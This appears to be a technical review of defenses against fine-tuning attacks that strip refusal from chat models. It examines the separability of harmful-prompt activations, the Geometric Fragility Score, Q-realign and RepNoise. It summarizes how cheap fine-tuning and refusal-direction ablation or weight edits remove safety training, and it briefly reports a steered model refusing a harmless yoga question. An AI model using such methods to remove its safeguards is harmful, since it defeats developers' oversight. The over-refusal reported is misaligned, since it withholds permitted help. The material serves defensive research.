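# Representation-Level Defenses Against Fine-Tuning Attacks and What They Show About the Separability of Harmful Prompts

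## What the separability account claims and how a defense can test it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. A fine-tuning attack undoes this by training the model further on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The model then complies with harmful questions, usually including ones well outside the attacker's training set. In a representation-level defense, the developer tries to make this attack harder by adding a round of training before anyone else has access to the model. This training acts on the model's internal activations, not only on its outputs.

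A simple classifier can tell the activations produced by harmful prompts from those produced by harmless ones. The separability account holds that the geometry of this separation determines how easily fine-tuning removes refusal. If it is right, a developer who changes the geometry should also change how much training an attacker needs. A defense that changes the geometry can therefore test the account as well as protect the model.

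### How little training the attack takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the standard demonstration. They trained two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with five passes over the data. The objective was the ordinary one for fine-tuning: find a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

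where $s_i$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the answer the attacker wants. They then put 330 harmful instructions to each model and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After ten examples, the share of answers with the worst grade went from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20, and the Llama run took five gradient steps.

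Both models are old, but newer ones resist fine-tuning attacks no better. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) reports attacks on six open models from four families, using 100 examples for each model. Refusal rates fell from above 90% to 6% or less on all six.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, the share of responses given the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Refusal may therefore depend on something easy to disrupt, which is part of what makes a geometric explanation attractive.

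(The term "fine-tuning attack" has a wider use as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also count hidden triggers that switch on bad behavior. The attacks that matter here cause what they call safety alignment drift, which needs no trigger.)

### Why the defense has to come before release

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps some control over it because the company can screen the customer's data, test the finished model, or mix refusals into the training set. Qi and colleagues tried mixing in refusals with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced the share of responses given the worst harmfulness grade from 91.8% to 23.0%.

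A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month. Filters shipped with the weights add little protection because users can switch them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer who publishes a corrected model can't make anyone adopt it.

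The safeguard therefore has to be in the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defense can at best increase the amount of training an attacker needs before the model complies. Without such a defense, the attack can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an attack by Lermen and colleagues that removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute. It is therefore useful to compare defenses by how much training it takes to undo them.

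### Measuring separation inside a model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for token $i$ at layer $l$ changes in two steps:

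$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the last token of a typical harmful prompt starts at (0, 1), attention adds (2, 0) and the MLP adds (3, 0), giving an activation of (5, 1), while the last token of a typical harmless prompt ends up with an activation of (1, 1).

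A linear probe is a classifier trained on such activations. It outputs $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. With $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ and $b = -3$, it labels a prompt harmful whenever the first entry of $\mathbf{x}$ exceeds 3.

Two numbers measure how well the probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random scoring gives 0.5. If the harmful prompts score 5 and 2 and the harmless ones score 3 and 1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.75. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, so means of 5 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1 give $d = 4$.

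AUROC levels off near 1, while the standardized gap $d$ can keep growing. If both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of 1 gives 0.76, a $d$ of 2 gives 0.92 and a $d$ of 4 gives 0.998, so two models can both have an AUROC of about 1 and very different gaps. Neither measure changes if every activation shifts by the same amount, although such a shift can move one whole group across the probe's threshold.

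The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. In the example it is (5, 1) − (1, 1) = (4, 0). Ablation deletes whatever part of an activation lies along a chosen direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x},$$

which turns (5, 1) into (0, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 1) as well. In two dimensions the groups now coincide.

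### Four claims inside one account

"Geometry governs fragility" runs together several claims, and the evidence for the weaker ones is much better than for the stronger ones. In rising order:

1. Activations on harmful prompts are separable from activations on harmless prompts.
2. Refusal depends on that structure when the model runs.
3. The structure, measured before fine-tuning, predicts fragility, meaning how little further training makes the model comply.
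4. Changing the structure changes fragility.

Probes can show that the groups separate, but very little else. A researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, so a good score shows that activations correlate with a property but not whether the model uses it (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gives an artificial case in which probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was random noise for the model's task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a wide survey of interpretability, still recommends care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information.

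Most of the separability of harmful prompts exists before any refusal training, so it can't on its own be what makes a model refuse. Lee and colleagues probed three base models, which had initial training on text but no safety training, and got AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944. The safety-trained versions of those models scored 0.946 to 0.976. Even a classifier that used only the words in each prompt, with no language model, reached 0.834 to 0.846.

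**Dependence when the model runs.** Testing this requires intervening on the model as it runs. The central experiment is by Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction. These means gave them a candidate direction for each layer and token. They then used a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose the direction that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, with little other change in behavior.

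They then ablated that direction at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 new harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these instructions before, but without the direction they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

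An attacker can make the ablation permanent by editing each weight matrix so that it never writes along the direction. After the edit, Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% under its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. The largest model in each family changed its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the edit left their general knowledge largely intact.

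This is strong evidence that refusal depends on a low-dimensional structure, but weaker evidence that the structure is the separation of harmful from harmless prompts. The harmful prompts in the experiment are also the ones the models refuse, so a difference of means mixes a representation of harm with a decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm", "danger" or something hard to name, and describe the result as an existence proof.

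Later work distinguishes how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into complying) can suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remains. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues, also as summarized in *Minionese*, found cones of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, though steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and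 refusing harmless ones.

This matters for the separability account because a harmfulness probe may measure a different feature from the one that refusal depends on. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also distinguishes recognizing harm from refusing. If that distinction holds, an attack could remove refusal while barely changing how separable harmful prompts are from harmless ones.

To test prediction, one measures many models, fine-tunes them and then checks whether the measurement sorted them correctly. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure, the Geometric Fragility Score, which combines separation, depth in the network and the angle to the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues come about as close as anyone to stating the separability account, but they describe their result as an association, not a calibrated forecast.

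Even an excellent forecast would not show that the geometry causes the fragility, because the same safety training could produce both. Some forecasts also make no use of prompt separability. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) computes how far a planned weight update falls within the set of weight changes to which the model's safety is most sensitive. That quantity depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the model, which seems right because different harmless datasets do different amounts of damage. Measuring the model's activations before fine-tuning could not capture those differences by itself.

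Defenses can test the claim that changing the geometry of a model's representations changes its fragility, because they change that geometry. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model so that harmful text leaves little usable information in its activations. Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is ablated.

Good evidence that refusal depends on certain layers at run time does not show that protecting those layers will preserve it. Lee and colleagues used activation patching, which copies one model's activations into another during a run, to find the depth at which clean activations restored refusal in an attacked Llama-3.1-8B. They then froze every layer up to that depth, 18 of 32, and repeated the attack with 100 examples. Refusal still fell to 1% or less, this time through changes to the layers above.

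### What each outcome of a defense would show

A defense may or may not alter the geometry, and it may or may not raise resistance.

| | Resistance rises | Resistance stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Geometry altered** | Fits the account, but only as weak evidence | Counts against the account if the geometry was still altered when refusal failed |
| **Geometry unaltered** | Resistance came from something else | No test, since the supposed cause never changed |

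Papers proposing defenses tend to report the top-left cell, which is easy to overinterpret because training a defense changes far more than the arrangement of activations. The model is trained on additional refusals. Its weights move to a region where the attacker's gradients may be smaller, which slows an attack at a given learning rate regardless of how the activations are arranged. The model may also lose some general ability and give useless answers to harmful questions, which a grader can mistake for safety. A fair comparison would need a second model trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the part of the objective that acts on activations. A series of models with increasingly altered geometry would be better still, because it would show whether resistance increases with the degree of alteration.

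Failures are more informative, provided that activations are measured during the attack, around the moment refusal fails, and not only before release. Suppose a defense cuts $d$ from 4 to 1, but the attacker still needs 50 steps to remove refusal, the same number as without the defense. If $d$ was still 1 at step 50, refusal disappeared while the developer's change to the geometry was still in place, which is evidence against the account. If $d$ had climbed back to 4 by step 10, the attack first erased that change, and the other 40 steps acted on what was in effect an ordinary model. That would show only that the change didn't last. This distinction is generous to the account, since one could argue that a geometry that an attack can undo in ten steps never had much effect on refusal.

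Resistance also needs to be tested at more than one attack budget (the data, learning rate and number of steps the attacker uses), because a single budget can make a defense look perfect or worthless. On Llama-3.1-8B, the layer freezing that Lee and colleagues tried resisted an attack with ten harmful examples but had collapsed by twenty-five. The result can also depend on how the answers are scored. In the same study, a classifier for explicit refusals and a separate safety model disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, mostly because harmless answers contained no explicit refusal.

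Two results would seriously weaken the separability account. In the first, two models' activations separate harmful prompts in the same way, but one model takes far more training to break. Something other than geometry would then determine how much training an attack needs. In the second, a defense changes the geometry and the change lasts until refusal fails, but the attack needs no more training than before. Changing that aspect of the geometry would then not be enough to change fragility.

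Both patterns depend on what counts as the same geometry. Equal AUROCs near 1 are poor evidence of it, as the formula above shows. Two models with the same $d$ can still differ in which direction separates the prompts, or in whether refusal depends on that direction. A defender of the account can always reply that the experimenters measured the wrong property, but this reply gets less convincing as more properties are matched. A serious test should probably match at least AUROC, $d$, the refusal direction and the effect of ablating it.

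## A score that predicts fragility from activations

In *Skin-Deep*, Lee and colleagues compute a Geometric Fragility Score from a model's activations alone to predict its fragility before anyone fine-tunes it. The score rises with the separation between harmful and harmless prompts and falls as the separating direction aligns with the refusal direction. They interpret a higher score as a sign of a more fragile model. The study covers 21 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but only seven were fine-tuned to test the prediction.

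### What training added to the activations

Plain separation would be a poor basis for a forecast, because base models already separate harmful prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions do. The score therefore starts from directions along which the trained model's activations vary a lot and the base model's vary little. Contrastive principal component analysis finds such directions. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and the contrastive version subtracts a penalty for variance in a second set:

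$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{v}\|=1} \mathbf{v}^\top\left(\Sigma_\ell^{\text{trained}} - \alpha\,\Sigma_\ell^{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{v}.$$

Here $\Sigma_\ell$ is the covariance matrix of a model's activations at layer $\ell$, so $\mathbf{v}^\top\Sigma_\ell\mathbf{v}$ is the variance along $\mathbf{v}$. Both models read the same prompts. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty on the base model's variance, and it can change which direction scores higher. Suppose direction A has variance 10 in the trained model and 5 in the base model, while direction B has 2 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 5 and B scores 1.99. With $\alpha = 100$, A scores −490 and B scores 1. Lee and colleagues use 100, which favors directions with very little variance in the base model, even if they carry little of the trained model's variance.

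The prompts were 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of matching length, and the activations came from the final token. The researchers computed the covariance matrices without using the harmfulness labels. They used the labels only to choose $\alpha$, based on how well a probe told the two groups apart. The resulting direction still separates the groups. When the researchers fitted it on half the prompts and tested it on the other half, Cohen's $d$ was 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Linear probes on these four core models were 90.4% to 95.9% accurate. Across 14 models, the smallest held-out $d$ was 1.69.

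### From directions to a score

The score adds up three quantities over the model's $L$ layers:

$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\left(1 - |\cos(\mathbf{v}_\ell, \mathbf{r}_\ell)|\right),$$

where $d_\ell$ is the separation along $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ and $\mathbf{r}_\ell$ is the refusal direction at that layer. The factor $\ell/L$ gives later layers more weight. The last factor removes credit for separation along a direction close to the refusal direction.

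In a model with two layers, where $|d|$ is 2 and 4 and the cosines are 0.5 and 0.25, the first layer contributes ½ × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second 1 × 4 × 0.75 = 3, for a score of 3.5. With $d$ unchanged but a second cosine of 0.75, the second layer would contribute 1 and the score would be 1.5. The score therefore depends on more than separability, and two models in which a probe separates harmful prompts equally well can get very different forecasts.

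The separation and the angle are also less independent than the formula makes them look. The refusal direction is the difference between the two group means, so the gap between the means along $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ is just the part of $\mathbf{r}_\ell$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}_\ell$. If the same prompts supply both, then

$$|d_\ell|\,(1-|\cos|) = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}_\ell\|}{s_\ell}\,|\cos|\,(1-|\cos|),$$

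where $s_\ell$ is the spread within the groups along $\mathbf{v}_\ell$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both group means equal 1 along (0, 1), the direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, so $d$ is zero there. A direction entirely away from the refusal direction thus contributes nothing, exactly like a direction entirely along it, and for a fixed $\|\mathbf{r}_\ell\|/s_\ell$ the contribution peaks at a cosine of 0.5.

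This makes the score hard to interpret. In the two-layer example, the cosine can rise from 0.25 to 0.75 at the same $d$ only if the spread triples relative to the gap between the means. If a developer instead rotated $\mathbf{v}_\ell$ toward the refusal direction and changed nothing else, the score would rise as long as the cosine stayed below 0.5, even though Lee and colleagues read a high score as separation that extends away from the refusal axis. The core models' cosines, averaged over layers, are all below 0.5, ranging from 0.10 to 0.33.

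The published scores also seem too small for the formula. They range from 0.16 to 2.33 across 16 models, but a single late layer with a $d$ of 3 and a cosine of 0.2 should add about 2. The ranking may have used an average over layers instead of the formula's sum. That would affect comparisons between models of different depth, because the sum gives deeper models higher scores, all else equal.

### The fine-tuning test

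Before fine-tuning anything, Lee and colleagues checked whether these directions matter for refusal. They removed one direction at one layer from each of six models and tested each model on 100 harmful requests. Refusal fell detectably in four of the six, but the direction responsible varied. Removing the leading ordinary PCA direction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 14% to 2%. The refusal direction was the effective one for Qwen-2.5-7B (86% to 68%) and SOLAR-10.7B (22% to 6%), while removing any of the three directions lowered refusal in Mistral-7B-v0.2. Removing the contrastive direction, which the score uses, detectably lowered refusal only in Mistral.

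So the test did not demonstrate a link between the scored direction and refusal in five of the six models, but it may have been too weak to find one. Other layers can restore the signal after a single-layer edit, and the refusal rate can't fall much in a model that refuses only 14% of harmful requests before the edit.

The forecast itself faced benign fine-tuning, not a fine-tuning attack. Lee and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on between 5 and 200 harmless instructions from Alpaca and then measured compliance with 50 harmful prompts. These are the results for all seven models, in order of score:

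| Model | Score | Before training | 5 examples | 10 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
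| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |

Gemma has the lowest score and is the only model below full compliance after 200 examples. Its 68% compliance rate is the mean of three runs, which ranged from 48% to 80%, so one unusual run probably doesn't explain the result. Lee and colleagues base their claim that the score predicts fragility on compliance after 200 examples, and they compare only the five models that complied with at most 10% of harmful prompts at the start.

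Gemma's result is weak evidence that the score predicts fragility. If the two were unrelated, the lowest-scoring of five models would still have the lowest endpoint one time in five. Gemma is also the only model from its family, so any other trait peculiar to it could explain the result as well as its geometry does. Gemma complied with every harmful prompt from 10 through 150 examples, which makes it about as fragile as the Qwen models. The dip in compliance at 200 examples looks more like a partial recovery of refusal than resistance to fine-tuning.

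The high-scoring end of the table arguably supports the score better. Tulu has the highest score of the seven models and was the first of the five initially safe ones to break, with 80% compliance after five examples when the other four were at 4% or less. If the ordering were random, there would be about a one in twenty chance that the highest-scoring model would break first and the lowest-scoring one would have the lowest endpoint. But that figure overstates the evidence for the score, because the two comparisons were chosen after seeing the results and the Tulu figure comes from a single run. Most of the remaining entries are too close to 0% or 100% to rank the models. A weaker attack would spread the models out and test the score more fairly.

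Separation alone would not have singled out Gemma. Its held-out $d$ was third among the four core models, while its peak separation in the ranking was the highest. Its average cosine with the refusal direction was also the highest, at 0.33, and Lee and colleagues attribute its low score to this overlap. They add that the experiment doesn't show that the overlap itself protects a model, and that the result may not hold for other attacks, amounts of training or training recipes.

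There is already some reason to doubt that the fragility score would carry over to harmful data. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned three chat models on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Gemma-2-9B had the worst harmful score, 67.11, compared with 60.38 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 44.23 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. By the fragility score, Gemma should have done better than Qwen. The two experiments differ in data and training, so this result doesn't refute the score, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to use it against attackers.

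An easy next test would be to fine-tune the three models that rank below Gemma: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and Mistral-Nemo-12B. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored only 0.160, about an eighth of Gemma's score. If it initially refuses harmful requests but stops refusing them after fine-tuning on ten examples, as the models already tested did, that would count against the score as a predictor of fragility.

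A more direct test would change the angle and measure the effect. *HARC* comes closest, with a training method that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together on harmful prompts in selected layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers (25 to 28) and stayed higher in later layers. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak prompt fell by a factor of 4.67. But the experiments did not include attackers who change the weights, so they do not show whether closer alignment with the refusal direction also slows fine-tuning.

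### Whether separation protects a model or exposes it

*Skin-Deep* treats separation, at a given angle to the refusal direction, as a sign of fragility, whereas Tan and colleagues treat the loss of separation as the damage. They measure separation with a version of Fisher's ratio, the distance between the two group means divided by the average distance of an activation from its own group's mean. This ratio resembles Cohen's $d$ but uses the whole activation space instead of one direction.

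In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this ratio was high in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning lowered it across most layers, and lowered it further when the data contained more harmful examples. The harmful score rose as the ratio fell, from 3.07 after training on clean Alpaca data to 40.38 with 5% harmful examples. Tan and colleagues also decoded answers directly from intermediate layers. In the original model, activations from about layer 20 onward produced refusals to nearly all harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on the more harmful data, fewer than 20% of prompts produced a refusal even at layer 30.

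Q-realign then tries to restore the separation during quantization, the conversion of a model to lower numerical precision, which many developers already do to save memory. Quantization has adjustable settings, such as the point at which it clips large weights. Q-realign tunes these settings layer by layer to keep activations on harmless prompts where they were and to push activations on harmful prompts further to the harmful side of a probe trained on the original model. The ratio went up in most layers, and the harmful score fell from 40.38 to 7.88.

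This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. Still, pushing activations toward the harmful side of a probe could trigger refusal directly, much as adding the refusal direction did in experiments by Arditi and colleagues. The greater separation would then be a by-product of the push, not the cause of the recovery. Q-realign also repairs a model after fine-tuning, which is different from increasing the amount of training needed to break it.

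Two other measures share Q-realign's sign. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, propose a score that rises as safe and unsafe material forms tighter and more distant clusters:

$$\text{AQI} = \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{\text{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{CHI}.$$

XBI, the Xie–Beni index, is the spread within clusters divided by the squared distance between their centers, so its inverse is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. CHI, the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. When Borah and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary conversations, the model's index dropped from 0.85 to 0.68, while a GPT-4-based rating of its behavior fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. They call this early detection of a hidden problem, but it could equally be a false alarm, because the comparison doesn't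 show that the behavior later got worse. They also warn that a value of 0.70 need not mean the same thing in two different models, and that topic or wording can produce spurious clusters. The second warning is serious because many of their safe prompts are trivia questions.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B during a fine-tuning attack with ten harmful examples. They projected its activations on harmful prompts onto a small set of refusal directions taken from the original model. The projections shrank as the attack success rate rose. Refusal directions re-estimated from the attacked model also differed from the original ones. These results fit the view that the damage from an attack is a loss of geometric structure, though they concern the structure of refusal, not the harmful–harmless distinction as a whole.

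Other findings suggest that the separation survives fine-tuning. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups in Llama-3-8B after benign fine-tuning. The model's position did change along a compliance direction, defined as the mean activation on harmful answers minus the mean on refusals. In the middle layers this direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for harmfulness, so a model could become more compliant while still representing harmful and harmless prompts differently. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026), which studies the sensitivity of the weights, also concludes that the internal safety representations survive. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a probe that Lee and colleagues fixed before their attacks kept working afterwards.

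(There is even a dissent about the starting point. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that activations from harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. That can be true of the regions as a whole while a probe still sorts most prompts correctly.)

Some of this disagreement comes from how separation was measured. Zhang and colleagues show the surviving separation in a two-dimensional plot, but two groups can move much closer together without changing a plot or an AUROC much. The training data also differed. The clearest losses in *Q-realign* came after training on harmful examples, while *DataShield* used none.

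The fragility score can even rise while separation falls. Suppose a late layer, counted at full weight, has a $d$ of 3.6 and a cosine of 0.9, so it contributes 0.36 to the score. If fine-tuning halves the gap between the group means and rotates the separating direction until its cosine is 0.5, with the spread unchanged, $d$ drops to 1 and the contribution rises to 0.5, although the model would count as worse off under both approaches.

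If the angle stays fixed, doubling the gap between harmful and harmless activations doubles the fragility score, but Tan and colleagues would count the same change as a repair. This disagreement matters to a developer choosing between defenses that widen the gap and defenses that narrow it. Neither side has good evidence. Q-realign and the two measures that share its sign track models during fine-tuning, so they can't show that a model with more separation at release would have resisted longer. *Skin-Deep* compares models at release, but its evidence comes mainly from Gemma.

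### Chat templates can distort the comparison

To contrast a trained model with its base model, a researcher has to choose the input text for each. A chat model normally gets its prompt inside a template, with special tokens that mark the user's turn, while a base model normally gets plain text. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) tested what happens when a researcher subtracts one model's activations from the other's without matching the format. The measurements covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, three of the four core models in *Skin-Deep*.

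The template mismatch made the effect of training look more complicated than it was, raising the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Giving both models the same template corrected this count, but the leading direction still mostly reflected a shift common to harmful and harmless prompts. Its cosine with the refusal direction stayed between 0.18 and 0.39.

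Nakamura removes that shift with a difference-in-differences. For each harmful prompt, the method subtracts the base model's activation from the trained model's, both under the template, and then subtracts the average difference for harmless prompts. For example, if training moves a harmful prompt's activation by (6, 3) and harmless prompts' activations by (5, 0) on average, the safety-specific part is (1, 3), which points in a quite different direction from the raw shift. With this correction, the cosines rose to 0.86 for Gemma, 0.77 for Llama and 0.50 for Qwen.

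The *Skin-Deep* ranking uses plain-text prompts, which should avoid the mismatch, but this creates a problem with the refusal direction. Without a chat template, the final token is part of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented rather than refusal. The cosine in the score may therefore compare the contrastive direction with the wrong reference. The separation also depends on format. Peak $d$ for Llama, Qwen and Mistral-v0.3 was between 2.4 and 3.0 in the plain-text ranking but above 7 with chat formatting, so Lee and colleagues advise comparing scores only within one extraction method.

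Gemma has the highest cosine with the refusal direction of the three models in both studies, despite their different methods, while Llama and Qwen swap places. But Nakamura also found a drawback to this closeness. Removing a single direction from a band of middle layers nearly eliminated Gemma's refusals, while Qwen needed about ten directions and Llama about twenty over a wider band. These experiments involved no fine-tuning, so they don't contradict the forecast, but they suggest that a developer who lowered the score by concentrating safety on the refusal direction could make the model easier to break by ablation, which an attacker who has the weights can do without any training.

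## Representation noising

The fragility score in *Skin-Deep* only measures activations, so it can't show what would happen if a developer changed them. Representation noising (RepNoise) changes them. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, start from the idea that safety training hides a model's harmful abilities without deleting them. On this view, the activations on harmful text keep their structure, and a fine-tuning attack only has to reconnect that structure to the output. RepNoise therefore trains the model before release until its activations on harmful answers resemble random noise, so that an attacker would have to teach the model harmful answers almost from scratch.

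The defense did very well in the main experiments. It is much less clear whether it worked by removing information, and most of the reasons for doubt are in the paper's own appendices.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

Several of the same researchers had already set out what a defense should achieve in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They call a model immunized if it meets four conditions:

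1. **Resistance.** In the strong form, no amount of harmful training pushes the model's harmfulness above a threshold that the defender sets. In the weak form, crossing the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can afford.
2. **Stability.** The model performs about as well on harmless tasks as it did before the defense.
3. **Generalization.** The model resists attacks that use harmful examples the defender never had, ideally including other kinds of harm.
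4. **Trainability.** Other people can still fine-tune the model on harmless data, about as quickly as before. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can train is also safe from attackers. But users who only want to do harmless training would then have a reason to undo the defense.

RepNoise is meant to provide the weak form of resistance. The researchers write in a blog post, also titled *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, that RepNoise fulfills the conditions "(somewhat)", which seems about right.

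### What the training does

The training data comes from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with answers. RepNoise needs pairs, in which a harmful answer and a refusal follow the same question. The main version uses 10,000 samples and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary language-modeling loss on the safe answers, and keeping it low preserves the model's normal behavior. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is the same loss on the harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises it and makes those answers less likely, a technique called gradient ascent. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from Gaussian noise. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the noise and ascent terms. (The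 paper defines its ascent term with a minus sign and then subtracts it, which taken literally would train the model to give harmful answers. The formula above follows the verbal description.)

Rosati and colleagues apply the ascent term at every layer by feeding each layer's activations directly into the model's output layer and raising the loss on the harmful answer. In RepNoise, both the noise term and the ascent term apply only to the answer's tokens, because the model still has to understand a harmful question in order to refuse it.

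The theoretical argument uses a formula by Achille and colleagues for the probability that training moves a network from one set of weights to another. This probability depends on the difference in loss between the two and on the gradients along the paths between them. Rosati and colleagues argue that a defender can lower this probability by minimizing the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between harmful text $X$ and the activations $Z$. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are independent.

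This derivation is more a motivation than a guarantee, because it drops the random part of training and sets one term of the original formula to zero. In *Representation Noising*, the slides for a talk on the work, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues also concede that RepNoise does not minimize the probability optimally. The slides treat larger gradients as an obstacle to the attacker, but *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning stays fast when gradients near the released weights are large.

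### Why gradient ascent needs a noise term

Gradient ascent can make harmful answers unlikely while leaving the activations almost unchanged. Suppose a harmful answer produces the activation (5, 1) in the last layer, and the output layer makes that answer more likely the larger the first entry is. Ascent can suppress the answer by setting the output weight on that entry to zero. The activation is still (5, 1), so an attacker only has to restore the weight.

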